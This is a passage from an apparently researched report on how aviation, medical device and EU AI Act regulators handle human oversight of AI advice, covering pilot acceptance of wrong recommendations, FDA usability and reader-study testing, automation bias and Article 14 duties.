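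However, as with MCAS, a failure's classification can depend on what the company assumes about the pilot. Suppose a diversion tool sometimes recommends an airport whose runway is too short. If the company assumes pilots will notice, it may classify the failure as major, so the bar does not apply. If it assumes they will follow the advice, the failure is hazardous or catastrophic, and EASA would not accept the tool.

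At the limit for major failures, the tool could make such a recommendation once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep a hazardous outcome within its own limit of once in 10 million hours, pilots could accept no more than this share of the bad recommendations:

0.0000001 / 0.00001 = 0.01

Pilots would have to reject 99 out of 100 wrong recommendations. The bar is therefore a much stronger safeguard if companies assume the pilot will follow each wrong recommendation when they classify it. This would exclude some useful tools, including ones that pilots would supervise well, but a company could present test results to justify an exception.

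EASA makes a similar point in general terms. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested that they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. (For AI tools that companies use in their own work, EASA has a separate test based on whether someone independently verifies the output.)

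### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. In comments to Halldale, ECA warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. That position conflicts with Level 2B, where the person has only partial authority. ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such situations and points out that AI can invent an answer without telling the user. It wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems.

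Keeping the pilot in charge makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the pilot will notice a wrong answer. Pilots already have full authority at Level 1B and can still accept bad advice. ECA's demand for transparency addresses this problem more directly, provided that pilots have time to use the information.

ECA and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, also call for "calibrated trust" and for training that preserves pilots' core skills in a joint 2025 paper. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. A company could test this by measuring how often pilots accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, which would be more informative than asking them whether they trust the system.

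The dispute over Level 2B may not affect many cockpits soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If that forecast holds, pilots will be accepting or rejecting advice from Level 1 systems until at least then. EASA's current guidance does not require anyone to measure how well they do this.

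## Medical devices: why the probability of use error is not estimated

Companies that make medical devices assess risk under an international standard, ISO 14971, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company can estimate both for a pump motor that might fail. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before they go on sale, advises companies to judge the risk of use errors, such as a nurse entering the wrong dose, by severity. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) calls the probability of use errors "very difficult to determine".

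The FDA defines a use error as a user's action or failure to act that the manufacturer did not expect and that led to a result the user did not expect. The result must have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and device failure must not be its only cause.

Not estimating the probability of use error conflicts less with ISO 14971 than it appears to, because the standard allows for cases in which a company can't estimate the probability of harm. The company then lists the possible consequences and works from that list. *Medical devices* (2020), ISO's companion report to the standard, gives guidance on these cases.

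IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability, also starts from consequences. A company identifies "hazard-related use scenarios", ways of using the device that could lead to harm, and selects which to include in a final test with users, according to comments by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*. The company can test all the scenarios or choose them by how severe the harm could be, so it doesn't need to know how often users will make errors.

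### The case for ranking by severity

FDA's main argument is that companies can't anticipate many use errors until they watch people use the device. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a device accepts a patient's weight only in kilograms, and American users type it in pounds. A nurse who types 154 for a 70-kilogram patient more than doubles any dose that depends on weight. An engineer who always works in kilograms may never think of this error, let alone estimate how often it will happen.

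The likelihood of even a known error varies a great deal with the user's skill and experience, how often they do the task, and where they do it. An error rate measured among specialists on a quiet ward could greatly underestimate how often a tired relative would make the same error with the device at home. Severity is easier to judge, because a doctor can say what a double dose would do to a patient without knowing how often it will occur.

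FDA therefore calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. The best reason for this approach is probably that it prevents a company from making a dangerous task look unimportant by assuming that people rarely get it wrong. NRC reviews that set the operator's failure probability to 1 prevent this too.

But severity alone is a crude guide to priorities. If users get one critical task wrong once in 20 attempts and another once in 20,000, and either error could kill, both tasks are classified the same way, as critical. The classification also depends on how much harm FDA requires for a task to count as critical. For products that combine a drug with a device, such as prefilled syringes, FDA's draft *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses for Drugs, Biological Products* (2024) counts a task as critical if an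 error could cause any harm, not only serious harm.

### From a list of tasks to a tested design

The company starts with a use-related risk analysis, which lists every task and what could go wrong with it. FDA's current format appears in Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two members of FDA's human factors team. Suppose a company makes software that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, and a nurse accepts or changes each dose. One row of the analysis might look like this:

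| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Check the recommended dose against the latest glucose reading |
| Possible use error | Nurse accepts a dose that is far too high |
| Hazardous situation | Patient receives too much insulin |
| Potential harm | Dangerously low blood sugar |
| Severity | Could be fatal |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | Software blocks doses above a limit and displays the reading it used |
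| Validation method | Simulated scenario with a wrong recommendation |

While the design is still changing, the company runs formative tests, in which people try out mock-ups or prototypes. It can ask participants to think aloud and use its own employees as participants. These tests often reveal errors that the analysis missed, and the company adds any new critical tasks to its list.

FDA prefers companies to address a hazard by changing the design, for example with connectors that fit only the right port. Protective measures such as alerts come next. Warnings in the manual and extra training come last, because users forget what they learned and may not have the manual with them. FDA counts automating an error-prone function as a design change. An AI adviser automates only part of the job, so it can prevent mistakes in calculating a dose but gives the nurse the new task of checking the answer.

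The validation test comes last and uses the final design. Participants should resemble real users, receive similar training and perform every critical task in realistic conditions. Some time should pass between training and the test, because people forget. The company has to define success for each task in advance. Observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers in time. They then interview the participants, because people don't always notice their own mistakes.

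### Why one error can matter more than the error rate

In an example from FDA, three participants in a validation test of an infusion pump started flushing the tubing while it was still attached to the patient. Observers couldn't tell why, but the three explained in interviews that the options on the screen had confused them. Two others had found the screen confusing but didn't make the error. The company redesigned the screen, and nobody made the error in the next test.

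If the first test had 15 participants, 12 of them (80%) did the task correctly, so the confusing screen would have met a pass mark of 80%. FDA doesn't use such pass marks. It says the purpose of the test "is not to quantify the frequency of any particular use error". The company has to find the root cause of each error or problem and decide whether the design could prevent it.

A single error can be enough to require a redesign. One error among 15 people is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 32%, so the observed rate is nearly useless as an estimate. But the cause may still be obvious, and a label that confused one nurse out of 15 could confuse thousands once the device is on sale. FDA expects the results to show no errors that both could cause serious harm and could be eliminated or reduced through better design. If the company changes the instructions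 or training instead of the design, it needs new test data to show that the change worked.

Some errors remain whatever the company does. In another of FDA's examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but one explanation was "that's just not how I do it". FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable here because further design changes would be unlikely to help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

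The lack of a probability causes most trouble when a company has to compare a device's benefits with its remaining risks. The company can identify a confusing screen without knowing how many people it will confuse, but it can hardly make that comparison without some idea of how often the error will happen.

### What 15 participants can show

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and possibly more for some types of device. If nurses and patients would use a device differently, the company needs 15 of each. The chance that an error appears at least once among 15 people is:

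1 − (1 − p)^15

Here p is the probability that any one participant makes the error.

| Probability of error per person | Chance that the test reveals it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

A test of this size is good at exposing errors that many people make and poor at exposing rare ones. To have a 79% chance of seeing an error that one person in 100 makes, the company would need about 157 participants. If all 15 participants succeed, the formula for error-free trials gives:

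1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A test with no errors is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%, so the test is too weak to support even the process industry's cap of one failure in 10.

FDA chose a sample of 15 people to find usability problems, not to measure error rates. It based the number on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner drew 100 smaller samples of each size from the results and counted how many of the known problems each would have found. Samples of five people found 86% of the problems on average, but one found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points, so FDA treats 15 as a practical minimum.

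The percentages offer limited reassurance because they cover only problems that the 60 people encountered. If a problem affects one person in 100, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 would encounter it, and it would then be missing from the total. Faulkner also tested ordinary software, not a medical device. FDA doesn't claim that a sample of 15 is statistically correct. It considers a formula for the right sample size extremely difficult to develop, because people differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem and nobody knows those likelihoods before the test.

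### The 2026 guidance on what to submit

In May 2026 FDA finalised separate guidance on how much of this work a company should include when it applies to market a device. The guidance took effect on 1 August and sorts applications into three categories:

| Decision point | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a change to an existing device? | Go to C | Go to B |
| B | Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling? | Category 1 | Go to C |
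| C | Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? | Category 2 | Go to D |
| D | Should FDA see validation test data, given the interface's history and complexity and the existing risk controls? | Category 2 | Category 3 |

Category 1 calls for a short summary, Category 2 for an explanation of why test data are unnecessary, and Category 3 for a full report that includes the risk analysis and the validation test. For example, a new single-use blood lancet has critical tasks but falls in Category 2 because it is simple and similar lancets have been on sale for years. An implanted pump whose programming device gets a new touchscreen falls in Category 3.

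FDA added decision point D after the 2022 draft, in which any critical task in a new device led straight to Category 3. A company that changes an existing device can now argue that its risk controls still work, but Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, quotes FDA as wanting "objective evidence" for this. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes That Will Affect Your Next FDA Submission* lists circumstances that favour testing, including complex interfaces, novel technology and recalls that FDA or the manufacturer has traced to use error. The first two could easily apply to an AI adviser. The change may not save companies much work. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, warns them to be ready to share test results they thought they could leave out, and expects that FDA inspectors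 may look more closely at human factors records.

The categories determine what a company submits but do not affect what it tests. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same validation standard as a similar Category 3 device. FDA's two human factors documents are nonbinding guidance, but the quality regulation is binding and requires many manufacturers to validate their designs and consider usability.

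FDA's draft *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) defined use-related risk as including probability, but its risk table was controversial because it had no column for probability. ISPE argued that the table was therefore a hazard analysis rather than a risk analysis and asked FDA to rename it. ISPE also pointed out that FDA recommended failure mode and effects analysis, which normally includes probability, while repeatedly telling companies that probability does not apply to human factors.

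FDA's final table has a separate column for the hazardous situation, as ISPE had requested, but still has none for probability. FDA also kept the name "use-related risk analysis". ISPE was right about the terminology, because a different name would have made it clearer that FDA wants companies to find and reduce hazards, not to calculate how much risk those hazards pose.

In August 2026 FDA also revised the 2016 guidance to match. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, FDA updated definitions, shortened the documentation section and deleted the sample report outline, but kept the central framework.

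### Over-reliance on AI output

FDA's process applies to AI devices as well as others, but none of its 2016 examples involves a user following wrong output. The closest example is the opposite error, in which earlier false alarms lead a user to ignore a valid warning that a device is overheating. FDA suggests fewer false alarms, a more prominent warning in the manual, and training.

Whether accepting wrong AI advice counts as a use error depends partly on what the manufacturer expects. If the insulin software's instructions tell nurses to check every dose, a nurse who accepts a dangerous one has departed from the expected use, and the software's mistake isn't the only cause of the harm. If the manufacturer expects nurses to follow the recommendation, the same event looks more like a device failure. It would be hard for a manufacturer to justify excluding nurses who have stopped checking altogether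 by calling this "abnormal use". The revised definition, as Research Collective describes it, covers deliberate acts that no further reasonable change to the interface could control, and automation bias is rarely deliberate.

AI-specific guidance is developing separately. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that covers usability as well as the model's performance. ISO (2026) has issued a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but the specification excludes large language models and generative AI. Fiala and Maiorana mention AI only as one of the features that keep changing what makes an interface "complex".

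One of their examples shows what a focus on the interface can miss. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions and leaves the screen unchanged. The application falls in Category 1, so the company submits no new human factors test data. That makes sense for errors caused by buttons and displays. But doctors may search less carefully as the software improves, like the control-room operator who stopped checking. FDA can ask for other evidence about the algorithm, and for some imaging AI this includes reader studies, which measure clinicians' accuracy with and without the aid. (Some decision-support software for clinicians is exempt from device regulation altogether.)

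A company could test for over-reliance within the existing process. FDA wants rare scenarios in the test if an error could cause serious harm, and it allows repeated use where that reflects normal practice. The insulin company could therefore give each nurse a long run of good recommendations and then a dangerous one. If a nurse accepted it, the company might learn in the interview that the glucose reading was hard to find, which it could fix. But the nurse might say only that the software had always been right, in which case no label or button caused the error.

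The company would then have to argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose that in 10,000 uses the software prevents 10 serious dosing errors and recommends a dangerous dose 20 times. If nurses accept one dangerous dose in 10, the software causes two serious errors and is clearly worth having. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were wrong after 54.5% of incorrect suggestions. If nurses accept dangerous doses at that rate, the software causes about 11 serious errors, more than it prevents.

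Even a test with 15 nurses could help. If none accepted the dangerous dose, the 18% upper limit would mean at most about four serious errors in 10,000 uses, well below the 10 prevented, but only if nurses are as careful at work as they are in the test. The company would at least have compared the benefits and risks in the same units, which FDA does not ask it to do in its human factors guidance.

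## Medical imaging AI: measuring clinicians with and without the aid

For some imaging AI, FDA requires evidence that clinicians are more accurate when they use it. That evidence usually comes from a reader study, in which the same clinicians interpret the same images with and without the AI. FDA doesn't ask manufacturers how likely a user is to make an error.

### Which devices have to show an improvement

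The requirement is one of FDA's "special controls", which are binding conditions for particular types of medium-risk device. The eCFR sets out different conditions for different imaging software:

| What the software does | Section | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Marks possible abnormalities | 892.2070 | Clinicians perform better with it |
| Characterises suspected cancers | 892.2060 | Clinicians perform better with it |
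| Finds and characterises abnormalities | 892.2090 | Clinicians perform better with it |
| Moves urgent scans up the queue | 892.2080 | Triage is effective |
| Measures structures in an image | 892.2055 | The software itself is accurate |

Under section 892.2070, test results must "demonstrate that the device improves reader performance in the intended use population". Section 892.2090 requires results showing that the device "provides improved assisted-read detection and/or diagnostic performance". It also requires the readers in the test to match the intended users in training, certification and experience, so a company that sells to emergency doctors can't test only specialist radiologists. Neither section sets a minimum accuracy or improvement.

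Developers of triage software don't have to test clinicians with and without the aid, presumably because clinicians are still supposed to read every scan in the usual way. For example, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that compiles the FDA's records of cleared devices, the developer of MammoSightAI, which flags suspicious mammograms, tested the software alone on 1,019 cases. But radiologists who get used to seeing urgent scans flagged may read the others less carefully, which a test of the software alone can't detect.

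FDA's guidance on applications for detection software says a manufacturer may also not need a new reader study for an updated product if it compares the old and new versions on the same images. The new version has to find more abnormalities without adding false marks, or make fewer false marks without missing more abnormalities, and both versions have to mark similar places. Innolitics reports that the evidence for a recent version of Saige-Dx, a mammography aid, consisted of two studies of the software alone. FDA justifies requiring reader studies in other cases by saying that "the reader is an integral part of the diagnostic process", which is equally true when a product is updated.

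### How a reader study works

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to compare clinicians' performance with and without detection software. The guidance is nonbinding and excludes devices under section 892.2090, but manufacturers of those devices use much the same study design.

The company first collects cases for which it can establish the correct diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy, a follow-up scan or a panel of experts who don't serve as readers in the study. If one patient in 200 has the disease, 480 consecutive cases would include only two or three patients with it. FDA therefore lets companies add diseased cases, which is called enrichment, and also cases that clinicians find difficult.

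Several readers then interpret every case twice. In a crossover design, each reader first sees half the cases with the AI and half without it. After a "washout" period of at least four weeks, which gives them time to forget the images, they reread the cases with the two conditions swapped, so any advantage of the second session affects both conditions equally.

If clinicians are meant to consult the AI only after forming their own opinion, they can read each case without the AI and then with it in one sitting. FDA warns that clinicians may report too little in the first reading because they know help is coming. One remedy is to withhold the AI's output for a random share of cases and to tell clinicians so only after they have committed to an answer.

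Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that readers identify, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear. Readers can raise their sensitivity by calling more cases abnormal, but this lowers their specificity. FDA therefore recommends a primary measure based on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold of suspicion. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. FDA cleared SMART-B, an aid for breast ultrasound, in July 2026 (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (SMART-B)* reports that the aid raised the average AUC of 16 radiologists by 0.073 on 589 cases.

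The analysis has to allow for luck in the choice of both readers and cases. With R readers and C cases, the variance of the measured improvement is roughly:

variance = (variance between readers) / R + (variance between cases) / C + (remaining variance) / (R × C)

Suppose the AI's effect has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between readers and 30 between cases. With 24 readers and 480 cases, these two sources of variation alone give a standard error of about 1.7 points. Adding readers could not bring it below 1.4 points, because they would all read the same 480 cases.

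### A fracture detector

BoneView, made by the French company Gleamer, marks possible fractures on X-rays. FDA cleared it in March 2022 under section 892.2090. In the study, 24 clinicians read 480 cases, according to Innolitics. Its reproduction of FDA's summary gives the sensitivity and specificity, from which the error rates follow:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 75.2% |
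| Fractures missed | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| Specificity | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| False alarms | 9.4% | 4.4% |

With the AI, readers missed about 30% fewer fractures and raised fewer than half as many false alarms, so they weren't just reporting fractures more readily. Even with the AI, they missed one fracture in four, and it was still cleared.

The summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 64.0% to 65.6% for sensitivity without the AI. If that interval accounted for differences between readers, the standard deviation of their individual sensitivities could be at most about two percentage points. So little variation would be remarkable among 24 clinicians, so the interval probably understates how much another group's result could differ. The 10-point improvement is large enough that the conclusion may still hold.

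Studies of other fracture detectors found quite different miss rates. The table uses Innolitics' records for OsteoDetect, FractureDetect and Rayvolve, whose studies each had 24 readers.

| Device | Cases | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | 480 | 35% | 25% |
| OsteoDetect (wrists only) | 200 | 25% | 20% |
| FractureDetect | 175 | 18% | 10% |
| Rayvolve | 186 | 13% | 4% |

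Clinicians without AI missed almost three times as many fractures in one study as in another. The most likely reasons are differences in the bones involved, the difficulty of the chosen cases and the clinicians' experience. The last column is therefore not a reliable way to rank the devices, and none of these figures can be taken as the general rate at which clinicians miss fractures.

### Is a miss rate a human error probability?

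A miss rate has the same form as a human error probability (HEP), but the figure for readers with AI averages over fractures that the AI marked and fractures that it overlooked:

overall miss rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of fractures that the AI marks, a is the readers' miss rate for those, and b is their miss rate for the rest. A safety case that relies on clinicians to catch fractures the AI misses needs a value for b.

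In a separate test on 8,918 X-rays, BoneView alone found 92.8% of fractures at its more sensitive setting. If it did equally well in the reader study, two very different kinds of behaviour could produce the overall miss rate of 24.8%:

| How readers behave | Missed when the AI overlooks the fracture | Missed when the AI marks it | Overall | Overall if the AI marks only 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
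| Search as carefully as they would without AI | 35% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Never look beyond the AI's marks | 100% | 19% | 25% | 35% |

The published result can't distinguish readers who examined the X-rays carefully from those who looked only at the AI's marks. The difference would matter in a hospital whose X-ray machines suit the AI less well. If the AI marked only 80% of fractures there, the careful readers would hardly be affected, but those who looked only at the marks would lose the whole benefit of the AI.

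The results are more informative about false marks. At the same setting, BoneView alone marked 18.9% of X-rays that showed no fracture, while readers using it raised false alarms on 4.4% of such X-rays. Even if every one of those false alarms came from a false mark, readers accepted at most 23% of the false marks. For marks made at its stricter setting, the limit is a much weaker 65%. These limits also assume that the two sets of images were similar.

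Readers also seem to have rejected a lot of correct advice, since they missed at least 19% of the fractures that the AI marked in both rows of the table. An accurate AI therefore doesn't guarantee that the clinicians using it will be accurate. Innolitics reports that in a study of Lunit INSIGHT DBT, a mammography aid, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.943, while 15 radiologists working without it averaged 0.898. That comparison doesn't measure how well the radiologists would do with the AI's help.

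Average reader performance is arguably the right measure for deciding whether to allow a device on the market. It reflects the errors the AI causes as well as those it prevents, so if over-reliance did more harm than the AI did good, readers would perform worse with the AI than without it.

### Results on cases where the AI was wrong

FDA does not ask for separate results on the cases the AI got wrong, either in the special controls or in its guidance on reader studies. It wants results broken down by factors such as the type, size and location of the abnormality and the imaging equipment. It also advises companies not to select extra cases according to how the AI performed on them. This advice is sensible for measuring the overall benefit, because including too many of the AI's mistakes would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

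A study contains few of the AI's mistakes. If half of the 480 BoneView cases had fractures, the AI would have missed about 17. The 24 readers would have produced around 400 readings of those cases, but 17 cases are too few to represent all the fractures an AI might miss. A company could still report how readers did on them, since it already has the data. FDA evidently expects clinicians to catch some of the AI's mistakes, because it recommends training them on typical examples of false marks and missed findings.

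A pathology study, *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026), shows one way to report these comparisons. Readers classified lung tumours as primary or metastatic (spread from elsewhere) with and without AI, four weeks apart. The researchers counted errors that a reader made alone but not with the AI as "rescued", and errors that appeared only with the AI as "induced". They also separated missed metastases from primary tumours misread as metastatic.

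BoneView's results show why this would help. Among 1,000 fractures, readers would find 104 more with the AI. It might have helped them find 104 that they would have missed alone and caused no new misses, or helped them find 204 and caused 100 new misses. Patients as a group do equally well either way, but in the second case the AI leads readers to miss 100 fractures that they would have found alone.

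The method compares a reader's two answers without checking what the AI advised, so an "induced" error could have followed correct advice, or the reader might have changed their mind anyway. Comparing each answer with the AI's output would identify errors made despite correct advice, and a second reading without AI would show how often readers change their minds on their own. Researchers can also plant errors, as in *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), which used hand-made marks with set error rates.

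### From the study to the hospital

Readers in a study know that no patient depends on their answers, which could make them less careful. They may also notice that an unusual number of cases are abnormal and become more suspicious. FDA warns of both effects. A miss rate from a study could therefore be higher or lower than in practice. As in simulator comparisons of air traffic controllers, the difference between miss rates with and without the AI is more trustworthy than either rate alone, though it still describes readers who are new to the AI.

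Some recent studies try to test clinicians in conditions closer to ordinary work. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two readers examined scans from 100 patients without knowing how many had aneurysms or how accurate the AI was. The researchers asked them to work at the pace of a routine day. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes a study in which 12 clinicians each read 500 consecutively collected cases from their own hospital, so the mix should be closer to what clinicians normally see. The readers still knew they were taking part in a study.

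A better test would follow clinicians as they treat patients. FDA accepts such field tests but notes that they may need an impractical number of patients if the disease is rare. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told FDA in February 2026 that prospective trials of AI devices "remain relatively lacking". When FDA wrote section 892.2070, a commenter asked it to require, where necessary, data from clinical use to compare with the results submitted before approval (FDA, 2020), but the section does not require this.

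In October 2025, the developer Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt many new imaging AI products from review before sale, including all three types that have to improve reader performance. The petition argued that radiologists readily detect changes that could affect safety. FDA refused in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that clinicians may not learn the true diagnosis before the AI's output has led to a wrong one. With a screening mammogram, for instance, they often need a biopsy to tell whether the AI's mark was correct. FDA also cited the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

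The American College of Radiology has proposed that hospitals monitor AI themselves, with an accreditation programme to check that they do. To learn how often its clinicians miss what the AI misses, a hospital would have to record the AI's output and the clinician's decision for each patient and compare both with the eventual diagnosis. It would also have to follow up patients whom both had cleared, because otherwise it would not discover many of their shared errors.

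## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and whether it can be tested

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. Companies must state how accurate the AI is, but the Act does not specify how often the person overseeing it must catch its mistakes. It is debatable whether companies have to set a figure for this themselves.

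The Act divides the work between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. For the insulin software described earlier, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. (Aviation gets these requirements indirectly, through Article 108.)

### What Article 14 requires

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article doesn't define "effectively", but it says the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the overseer is partly a final safeguard.

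The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, for example by blocking doses above a limit, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second nurse check large doses. It can also do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do:

| Ability | Example with the insulin software |
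|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The nurse knows which patients it handles badly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The nurse knows that people tend to accept its doses unchecked |
| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse knows what its confidence score refers to |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The nurse can enter a different dose |
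| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The nurse can switch it off without interrupting treatment |

The provider has to make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate", but it doesn't have to guarantee that overseers will do them. The duty on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only awareness of the bias, not resistance to it. A nurse who has passed a course on automation bias can still accept a dangerous dose recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

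The only number in Article 14 is in its last paragraph, which covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each checker, working alone, would accept a false match one time in 10. If their errors are independent, both will accept it once in 100. Under the formula nuclear analysts use for high dependence, the second checker's error probability rises to 0.55 once the first has erred, so both will accept it about once in 18. Keeping the checks separate therefore matters at least as much as the number of checkers. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which probably covers many of the likely users.

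### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital using the insulin software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must report serious incidents immediately.

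"Competence" is the closest these duties come to a performance standard. A hospital could show it with qualifications and training records, without finding out how many wrong dose recommendations its nurses accept. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's measures, so the hospital decides how many recommendations a nurse has to review in an hour. That workload could affect the miss rate more than any feature of the interface.

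The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If the system makes 100 recommendations a day and 1% are wrong, six months of logs would contain about 180 wrong ones. If the logs also recorded the nurses' decisions, the hospital could estimate their human error probability, but Article 26 doesn't require this.

### Do the Act's thresholds cover the overseer?

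The Act sets testing and reporting requirements for AI systems, but Article 14 contains no equivalent for the human overseer. *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market.

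Suppose the insulin software recommends a dangerous dose in 2% of cases, and the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable if such a dose reaches a patient no more than once in 1,000 recommendations. Nurses can then miss at most this share of the dangerous doses:

0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05

The provider has to declare the software's accuracy. It is less clear whether it has to test the 5%.

There is a good textual argument that the Act requires providers to test human oversight. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, which include Article 14. Article 9 also requires testing against thresholds set in advance. Providers must also estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Accepting advice without checking it is clearly foreseeable, since Article 14 names the tendency.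 Suppose a provider judges the remaining risk acceptable because nurses will catch 95% of dangerous doses. That judgement depends on the 95% figure, so it would be odd if the Act exempted the figure from testing.

The opposing argument is that Article 9 requires providers to test the AI system against thresholds appropriate to its purpose, and a nurse isn't part of the system. The thresholds can't apply to every requirement in the same section of the Act, because the section also requires technical documentation and record-keeping, for which a probabilistic threshold makes little sense. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes a hospital's decision to leave one nurse in charge of 40 patients. The legislators also wrote a duty to declare accuracy into Article 15, and could have written a similar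 one into Article 14.

These are good reasons not to hold the provider responsible for the hospital's night shift, but they are less convincing about the provider's own design. Whether trained nurses can spot a dangerous dose depends heavily on the screen they use, and Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. A provider that relies on nurses to make its remaining risk acceptable should therefore have to test their performance against a threshold. The provider would choose that threshold, and Article 9 sets no minimum. It could in principle require nurses to catch only half of the dangerous doses, if it could defend the resulting risk as acceptable. These duties don't apply until the end of 2027, so courts have not yet had a breach to rule on.

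### The harmonised standard

A standard could settle the question in practice. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow the standard meet the requirements it covers. Following it is voluntary, but most providers will probably want that protection.

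The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it was once part of a broader draft that also covered logging and transparency. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service and is not sector-specific.

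According to its contents list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is organised around three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It has clauses on how quickly the overseer has to react, on overload, and on what to do when nobody could intervene in time. Another clause limits the risk that can remain when the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. The draft also covers how to keep reviewers independent in remote identification.

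The draft also has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", so its drafters evidently think a test is possible. That clause could require a test and perhaps set a pass mark, but it shares a single page with the clause on awareness of automation bias and the start of the next topic, so it has little room to specify the participants, the sample size or the kinds of error to include.

While the European standard is pending, other documents fill some of the gap. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, revised its guideline on Article 14 in December 2025. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

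Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the Commission should also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act into the risk and quality management that makers of regulated products already do. By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale, with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. Neither is specifically about human overseers, but the template would be a sensible place to ask how often they accept wrong outputs.

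### When the duties apply

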